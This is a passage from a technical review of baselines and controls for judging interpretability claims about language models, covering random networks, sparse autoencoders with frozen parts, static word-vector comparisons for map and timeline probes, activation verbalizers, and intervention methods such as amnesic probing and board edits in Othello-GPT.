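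The researchers tried the test on probes for three properties, using 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks. At a 5% threshold, at least five of the 100 random networks must have matched the trained one at each layer. This is probably because the probes used the average of a sentence's activations, which preserves much of the information about which words occur, and a word such as "awful" often reveals the sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, though, so it might have been significant with a larger sample.

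For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT remained significantly better than the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

The last experiment used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers scored only slightly higher than the random ones, but the difference was unmistakable, at about 25 standard deviations. Most of what the probe could predict was already available in the embeddings, so the later layers added little that a linear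 probe could extract. This doesn't mean that the model learned little geography, because training had produced those embeddings.

Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether training the later layers mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the trained network's activations, which takes almost no compute. Rotation doesn't affect the accuracy of an unrestricted linear probe, so every random score equals the real one and $\hat{p} = 1$. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence for particular directions.

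To apply the test to Chen and colleagues' return forecasts, researchers would pass the news alerts through at least 20 copies of Gemma with random weights, train an SAE on each copy and build a portfolio from each SAE's features. If several of these portfolios had Sharpe ratios close to the original 5.22, the words of the alerts would be enough to explain that result. If none did, Gemma's training must have contributed something.

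### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

To test the dictionary itself, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, they reasoned, an SAE that couldn't learn them should score much lower. They trained three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate each one.
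- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, so the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and may move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The paper's headline is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on the accuracy of automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, the test from SAEBench that moves Paris to Japan. However, these figures come from whichever baseline did best on each test. The results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds, are more mixed:

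| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on one-feature probing but does badly at causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The soft-frozen decoder also produced the high label scores. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

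Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs also overstates the statistical results. Korznikov and colleagues compared them on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each version had only three seeds, so some of the other comparisons may have missed real differences. The gaps are still small for SAEs with random directions or encoders.

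### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves more freedom than it may seem to. If $r$ is the random starting direction, training can move it as far as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length one at right angles to $r$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature of the model. By choosing $u$ well, training could raise that to about 0.6.

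Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that any of their 73,728 random directions starts within the permitted angle of a given feature. This rules out a close match by luck, but training could still produce a partial match. The encoder is also entirely free to learn when the model's own feature is active.

When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. With the same kind of random directions fixed in place, it was 0.562. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. Most of the soft-frozen dictionary's success at editing therefore seems to depend on the movement it was allowed. At the other two layers tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there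 show little.

The freedom to move matters much less for probing, where one-feature accuracy was 0.659, 0.639 and 0.637 at the three limits and 0.669 with no movement. The permitted movement therefore seriously weakens the claim about causal editing but barely weakens the claim about prediction.

Chanin ran two controls that help explain the difference. He took a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so each feature kept its activation pattern but received another feature's direction. He also built an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusted to have the same number of active features.

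| Version of the SAE | Probing, five features | Probing on 113 datasets | Label score | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder and decoder | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the directions had no effect on probing or label scores, because those tests use only the feature strengths, which come from the encoder. This is why a frozen decoder can do so well on them. The return forecasts come from a regression on feature strengths, so they would be identical even if every feature had the wrong direction. Predictive success therefore can't validate the directions that researchers add to the model's activations to steer it.

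The fully random SAE did clearly worse on every test, so the trained encoder had learned something useful. But the random SAE still reached about 74% probing accuracy, and Chanin warns that someone could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE's size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept.

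### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They matched every SAE to the data by giving it exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, which nobody could do for a real model. They then checked whether each true direction closely matched one of the SAE's directions.

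In the easier setting, all the true features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to requiring exactly 20 active features on every input, whereas BatchTopK requires only an average of 20 over a batch.

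In the more realistic setting, some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. A feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs barely affects the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make an SAE learn it. The dictionary might therefore lack a feature for a rare event that is important to an investor, such as a particular kind of bankruptcy.

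Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic setting would be even harder, because the features in their artificial data were independent of one another. But their data may be harder than a real model in another respect, since they packed 20 active features into 100 dimensions, whereas their SAEs for Gemma had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. Heap and colleagues used less crowded artificial data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time, and found that an ordinary SAE could recover the features almost perfectly if they set the sparsity penalty well. TopK scored almost perfectly in the easier setting, so recovery was possible there, but its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one.

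In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more like language. The data has 16,384 features, which Chanin also used to test sparse probing. These features share 768 dimensions, and some tend to occur together. Many form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever", for example, can be active only when "dog" is. The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 features because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE.

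Each SAE feature was scored as a detector for the planted feature it resembled most. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, averaged an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the activations with the true labels reached an F1 score of 0.974 and an AUROC of 0.9999. Linear probes could therefore decode the planted features almost perfectly from the same activations that the SAEs decomposed imperfectly.

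Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction of any design but was poor at recovering the planted features. It selects features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the planted features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. They conclude that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. They regard the benchmark as a best case because its planted features really are fixed directions, and they expect designs that fail on it to have little chance of working on real models.

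SAE designs ranked differently in the synthetic studies. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same benchmark with 20 active features, TopK was best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true and learned directions, and Matryoshka was worst, at 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, though they hadn't tested TopK. The two groups used different training settings and averaged the similarities differently, so a design's rank may depend on these choices as much as on the design itself.

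With a real model, researchers can at least check whether retraining an SAE produces the same features. Chanin cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred when they retrained with a different random seed. Benchmark scores can hide this instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one-feature probing scores of 0.719 for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 0.730 for one trained on 50 million. According to its subtitle, functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

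## Baselines that never look inside the model

A network with random weights still processes the text, so it can preserve much of what the text contains. A simpler comparison keeps the same predictor and outcome but replaces the model's activations with fixed word vectors, the plain text or a different model's activations. If the replacement predicts the outcome nearly as well, the original prediction's success is weak evidence about anything specific to the original model.

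### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran names through the models, including those of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and kept the activations at each name's last token. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a figure's year of death. On names the probes hadn't seen, those trained on the smallest model, which has seven billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.88 for places and 0.79 for years of death. Those trained on the largest model reached 0.91 and 0.84. Nonlinear probes did little better.

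Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the world. They concluded that their results supported coherent representations and that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

They also described how their probes could be misleading. Suppose Llama-2 has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, but doesn't represent where countries are. A linear probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude. It would then place every French town near the middle of France and score well, even though France's location would be encoded only in the probe's weights.

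To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probes' training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right position relative to the others, but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has a map, because the model might also have features for larger regions.

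### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with three sets of static embeddings: GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. These assign each word 300 numbers based on which other words occur near it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, and used the same names, training-test split and kind of regression. Barenholtz also repeated the Llama-2-7B probe and nearly reproduced the published results, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. The figures below are for the test names that GloVe covers.

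| Input to the prediction | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Only the correct country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The third set, fastText, reached 0.59 for coordinates and 0.57 for year of death. Static vectors can predict these values because the words associated with a place often indicate roughly where it is. For example, the vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue".

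The baseline in the last row of the table gives each place the average coordinates of its country in the training data, without using any representation. It can't distinguish Marseille from Lille, but its R² is still at least 0.96 because nearly all the variation in coordinates is between countries. A probe can therefore get a high R² just by identifying each place's country.

Barenholtz tested for location information beyond the country by subtracting each country's average from the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlating the remainders. Predictions based only on the country would score zero. For latitude and longitude, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia, and 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for that country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for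 longitude. The predicted differences within countries were so noisy that removing them improved accuracy. No representation put historical figures from the same century in a meaningful order.

Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage is mostly in coarse sorting, but another result in the paper suggests that this understates what Llama-2 represents. A probe trained on the whole world concentrates on the large differences between countries. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. Overall R² fell to almost zero, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has a fair amount of linearly decodable information about position within countries, and most of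 it is not in the static vectors. That information could still come from sorting places into states or provinces.

### Vectors for the right Paris

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. On the names with such a vector, Wikipedia2Vec had an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.77 and 0.81 for Pythia and 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2. For year of death, its R² was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for Pythia and 0.82 for Llama-2.

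The entity vectors matched Pythia less closely on median error than on R². Their median error was 2,448 km, about twice Pythia's 1,192 km, while Llama-2's was 758 km. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large misses can cancel Pythia's advantage on typical predictions.

The entity vectors also had two advantages. Barenholtz chose the vector for the intended Paris, whereas a language model has to infer which Paris is meant from the name. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, which was the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support this much prediction, not as a fair competitor to Llama-2.

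### Leaving out whole continents

A harder test was to train on four continents and predict the fifth. Every representation had a negative R², meaning it did worse than guessing the average coordinates. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

This result is hard to interpret because a model with a good map might fail too. The probe has to learn to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude, and a linear conversion that works for four continents may not extend to the fifth. The equivalent test for time separated the representations better. When Barenholtz left out blocks of death years, R² was low but positive for the language models (0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia) and negative for GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors, which did worse than guessing the average.

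### How word counts produce circles and timelines

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why static vectors contain such structure. These vectors depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Suppose that for two months $i$ and $j$ this depends only on the time between them:

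$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{gap between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur close together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, and $C$ is some function of the gap. Karkada and colleagues prove that the main components of the vectors are then waves. For month number $m$, the vector is proportional to

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

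If the co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap, as it roughly does in real text, the amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ get smaller, so the first pair of components dominates and the months form a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and a linear probe can combine its components to recover the year. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

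The circle remained even after every sentence that mentioned two months was deleted, because many other words, such as "snow", also vary with the season and still link December to January.

We should therefore expect a language model to contain circles and timelines because of the statistics of its training text. But Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such curves to add and subtract, so a structure that comes from word statistics can still be part of how the model computes.

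Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, offer an interpretation closer to Gurnee and Tegmark's. They used commercial text embeddings, without access to the networks behind them. They took the difference between the embeddings of early and late State of the Union speeches and projected other speeches onto the resulting axis. This recovered a meaningful chronological order, which they take as further evidence that language models form grounded representations of the world. But speeches from 1990 and 2015 name different wars and technologies. The embeddings they list all come from neural language models, so comparing them can't show whether averaged word vectors would have produced much the same order.

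### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to two claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 language models. They wrote sentences about painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, and about related situations without pain, such as footsteps approaching from behind. In three of the models they first checked SAE features, but those labelled "pain and suffering" often responded to something else. They then took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "pain direction". On sentences left out of the calculation, this direction separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00.

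Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, while the best baseline from surface features such as keywords reached 0.73. The static vectors also reproduced a pattern that had seemed to show that the pain direction was specific to pain. In the language models, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a fear direction when Tagliabue and colleagues calculated it by subtracting frightening sentences, which removed much of what the two directions had in common. The similarity rose to 0.58 when they measured both directions against neutral sentences. In static vectors, the same change raised it from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61. The language models were clearly better at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, where the static vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71.

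Tagliabue and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper that their own static vectors separated pain almost as well as Barenholtz's but failed other tests. One test used 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted or manipulated the model, and in others the user described their own suffering. Scores on the pain direction averaged 1.03 standard deviations higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering, while the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 for four sets of static vectors. Scores on the pain direction also fell when the team changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", which keeps nearly all the words.

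This is good evidence that the direction depends on who is doing what to whom, which averaged word vectors barely capture, but weaker evidence that it represents pain. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that it could track the pain of whoever is speaking, since they recorded the activations just before the model's reply. Conversations about users' physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm, also scored lowest of the 21 kinds, below casual chat, which is odd if the direction represents pain.

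Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made the second claim in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They calculated directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories that Claude wrote under instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym. These instructions were meant to ensure that the directions captured the concept and not the word.

The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that someone else had generated with the same instructions. Static vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Even with no training stories, the vector for the emotion's name identified 28% to 33%. A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still be about arrest, unemployment and divorce. The test shows that the ban doesn't rule out word associations,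 but it doesn't show how much Claude adds to them, because Barenholtz had no results for Claude on these stories.

### What the static baseline leaves open

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even for new names, can't distinguish a model of the world from associations between words, but does not claim that language models lack such a model. The language models' remaining advantage could come from richer associations or from something different in kind. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, and larger ones might differ.

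Static vectors also can't explain the results of experiments that alter the model. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated with release dates. They gave the model the title of a song, film or book and the start of a year, "19", and the decade it predicted changed when they fixed the neuron at different values. Steering with the pain and emotion directions is also evidence of this kind.

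### Describing activations in words

Some tools use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to translate the activations of the model being studied, called the target, into ordinary language. A researcher might give the verbalizer the target's activations for "United States" and ask which currency the country uses. The answer "dollar" wouldn't show that the fact came from the target, because the verbalizer could have learned it in its own training.

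*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such tools. Patchscopes inserts one token's activations into the verbalizer without training it further. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) inserts every token's activations and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model. The baseline was the original model, given the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers on six kinds of factual question.

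| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither tool did better than a model given only the input text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 0.64 on the same questions, equal to LIT. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text from the activations and answering from facts it had already learned. These results don't prove that LIT works this way, but the questions can't rule it out, because the target model and the verbalizer have learned the same facts.

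Li and colleagues therefore trained the target on biographies of invented people. In one version, people's details matched what their names suggested, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for text alone. When Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people before training, the scores fell to 3% for LIT and 2% for text alone. With invented names and invented details, both tools scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers. LIT's 72% must therefore have depended heavily on guessing from names.

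They also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on the invented people but not the target. A faithful translation would have contained none of these facts, yet LIT answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but they can't have come from anything the target had learned about these people.

The verbalizers may not be the only cause of the failures. In a related test with a target model that had learned facts about the invented people, a linear probe on its activations was only 18% to 38% accurate, so those facts may have been hard to extract by any method. Li and colleagues also tested only models with about eight billion parameters.

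### Predicting one model's errors from another

Researchers have often trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it will answer a question correctly, which seems more closely tied to the model's internals than predicting share prices. Such a probe might only be detecting how hard the question is, since some questions are hard for every model, but researchers have sometimes taken these probes' success as a sign of self-knowledge in the model.

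Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained whole language models to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without seeing the answers, Llama3-70B scored 77.6% when predicting its own success, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.2% when predicting Llama's. This comparison is not very informative, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would score about as well. But when the models could see the answers, Qwen, the stronger of the two, predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

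Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with probes in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave questions to three models with seven to nine billion parameters and trained probes on the activations at the end of each question, before any answer. For each model, they compared a probe on its own activations with probes on other models' activations. When the other models included a larger Qwen model, the advantage of using a model's own activations ranged from −0.012 to 0.021 in AUROC on three sets of factual questions. Using a model's own activations gave no advantage on mathematics.

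So another model's activations are usually about as good for predicting a model's errors. But Ashuach and colleagues noticed that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which meant a probe on Llama's activations could predict Gemma's errors by predicting Llama's. So they tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a particular fact. On mathematics there was still no consistent advantage.

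The selection of questions may have enlarged this gap. If a probe on Llama's activations partly relies on signs that Llama will be right, those signs mislead it on every question where Gemma differs. A small gap could therefore come from misleading information in Llama's activations as well as useful information in Gemma's. Either explanation requires some information specific to one model, and the gap appeared for all three models. The activations therefore probably contain a little model-specific information about factual recall, but most of a probe's success doesn't depend on it.

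Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, preceded by "This text discusses". Probes on activations for these lists kept 54% to 75% of the above-chance performance on factual questions, so much of what the probes detect may be whether the topic is familiar. On a set of school arithmetic problems, performance fell to chance, presumably because you can't tell from "savings account" how many steps a problem has.

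### Baselines for returns and diagnoses

Similar comparisons would make claims about returns and diagnoses easier to judge.

| Baseline | For returns | For diagnoses | What a close result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | Past average return of each company and industry | Disease rate by hospital, age and sex | The features mainly identify the group |
| Simple measurements | Word counts in the alert, recent returns | Fragment lengths, volumes of brain regions | The input is predictive without a network |
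| Static vectors | Averaged word vectors, with and without a vector for the company | Averaged word vectors of the written report, where there is one | Fixed associations are enough |
| A different model | Activations of another language model | Activations of a network trained on other data | The information is not specific to this model |
| The plain input | The alert and a direct question to a language model | The scan and a direct question to a model that accepts images | Nothing depends on extracting features |

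The price-chart and brain-scan studies already include some of these baselines, but the Financial Brain Scan doesn't.

A static vector for each company would also help detect look-ahead bias. The vector doesn't change with the day's alert, so a portfolio based on it can't profit from the news. If vectors trained on text up to 2024 predicted returns in 2020, but vectors trained on text up to 2019 didn't, look-ahead bias would be the likely explanation. Gemma's features could predict returns for the same reason.

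Each method should have a similar number of inputs. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2's activations to 300 components, as many as the static vectors have, the R² for places fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86, so Llama-2's extra dimensions explain little of its advantage over them.

Researchers could then add the SAE features to a regression that already contains the baselines and measure how much its predictions improve on new data, as Hewitt and colleagues did for word identity. They should also check where the improvement occurs, because features that only separate companies or hospitals may be no more informative than the country labels that scored 0.96 on the map.

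## Interventions that test whether a model uses a feature

A feature could outperform all of these baselines and still have no effect on the model's output, because these comparisons don't test what the model does with its activations. To find out whether later layers use a feature, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a language model has read the report about the bankrupt retailer, and someone asks it whether the retailer can still pay its suppliers. A researcher could test the "bankruptcy" feature by ablation, which means removing it:

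1. run the model up to the layer that contains the feature;
2. subtract the feature's contribution from the activations;
3. run the remaining layers and compare the new answer with the original one.

For an SAE feature with strength $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, the altered activations are $h' = h - z_j d_j$. For a direction $d$ of length one that didn't come from an SAE, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses

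$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. This sets the activation along $d$ to its average value instead of zero, which may itself be an unusual value.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another:

1. run the model on the bankruptcy report and store the activations;
2. run it on a matching report about a healthy retailer;
3. partway through the second run, replace some of the activations with the stored ones;
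4. see whether the answer moves towards the one for the bankrupt retailer.

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, as in the experiment that made Gemma more or less optimistic about share prices. It can show that later layers respond to the direction, but it may push the activations to levels the model never reaches by itself. Ablation more directly tests whether the model relied on the feature for a particular answer. Patching uses only values the model produced, but it may combine them in ways that never occur naturally.

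### Properties that a task does not need

An early test changed the training data instead of the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A comparison version had the same number of sentence pairs but mixed tenses.

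Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. For one design, accuracy was 82.9% when the networks had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when they had been trained on the past tense alone. The probes can't have relied on memorised verbs, because their training and test sentences used different verbs. Results were similar when probes predicted whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

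Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead in the same design, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. But even these networks encoded tense about equally well whether or not it could help with their task.

They also built an artificial task in which a network classified pairs of strings by whether they started with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. A large language model has far more capacity, so it could easily encode bankruptcy in a way that a probe can detect but no later part of the model uses.

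### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe used and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

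"Amnesic Probing" tested how deleting a linguistic property from BERT's representations affected its word predictions, 94% of which were correct before any deletion. The paper included two controls. One deleted the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels for the property back to the model after the deletion and retrained its output layer, to see whether losing the property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

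| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deletion | Random directions deleted | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
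| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. Deleting part-of-speech information, by contrast, did much more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

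The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves little information of any kind, and deleting random dimensions was nearly as harmful. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed other information.

The harmless deletions were made while BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the task is harder.

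### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

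Nonlinear probes on the trained model's activations classified board squares as black, white or empty with as little as 1.7% error, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy. This shows that the board state can be decoded from the activations, but the model might have chosen its moves without using it.

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then let the model continue. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the board with that square changed, so the researchers could count the illegal moves among the model's top predictions and the legal moves it missed. Judged against the edited board, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

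The impossible boards make this unusually good evidence. The model had never been trained on a game that led to one of them, yet its predictions changed as the rules required. A random disturbance might have made the predictions worse, but it is very unlikely to have produced the right set of moves.

Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had at least 20% error, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed a disc's colour about as successfully as the earlier method, with an average of 0.10 errors. Making an occupied square empty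 averaged 0.02 errors.

Both kinds of edit worked, so their success didn't show whether "black" or "mine" was closer to the unit the model uses. The linear version's simplicity is evidence for "mine", and so is the finding that some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) attend only to one player's moves.

The board doesn't fully explain Othello-GPT's moves either. Late in the game, the legal moves could often be decoded at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler shortcuts are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in these positions, averaging 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use several methods at once.

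In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the decoding result was peculiar to one small transformer.

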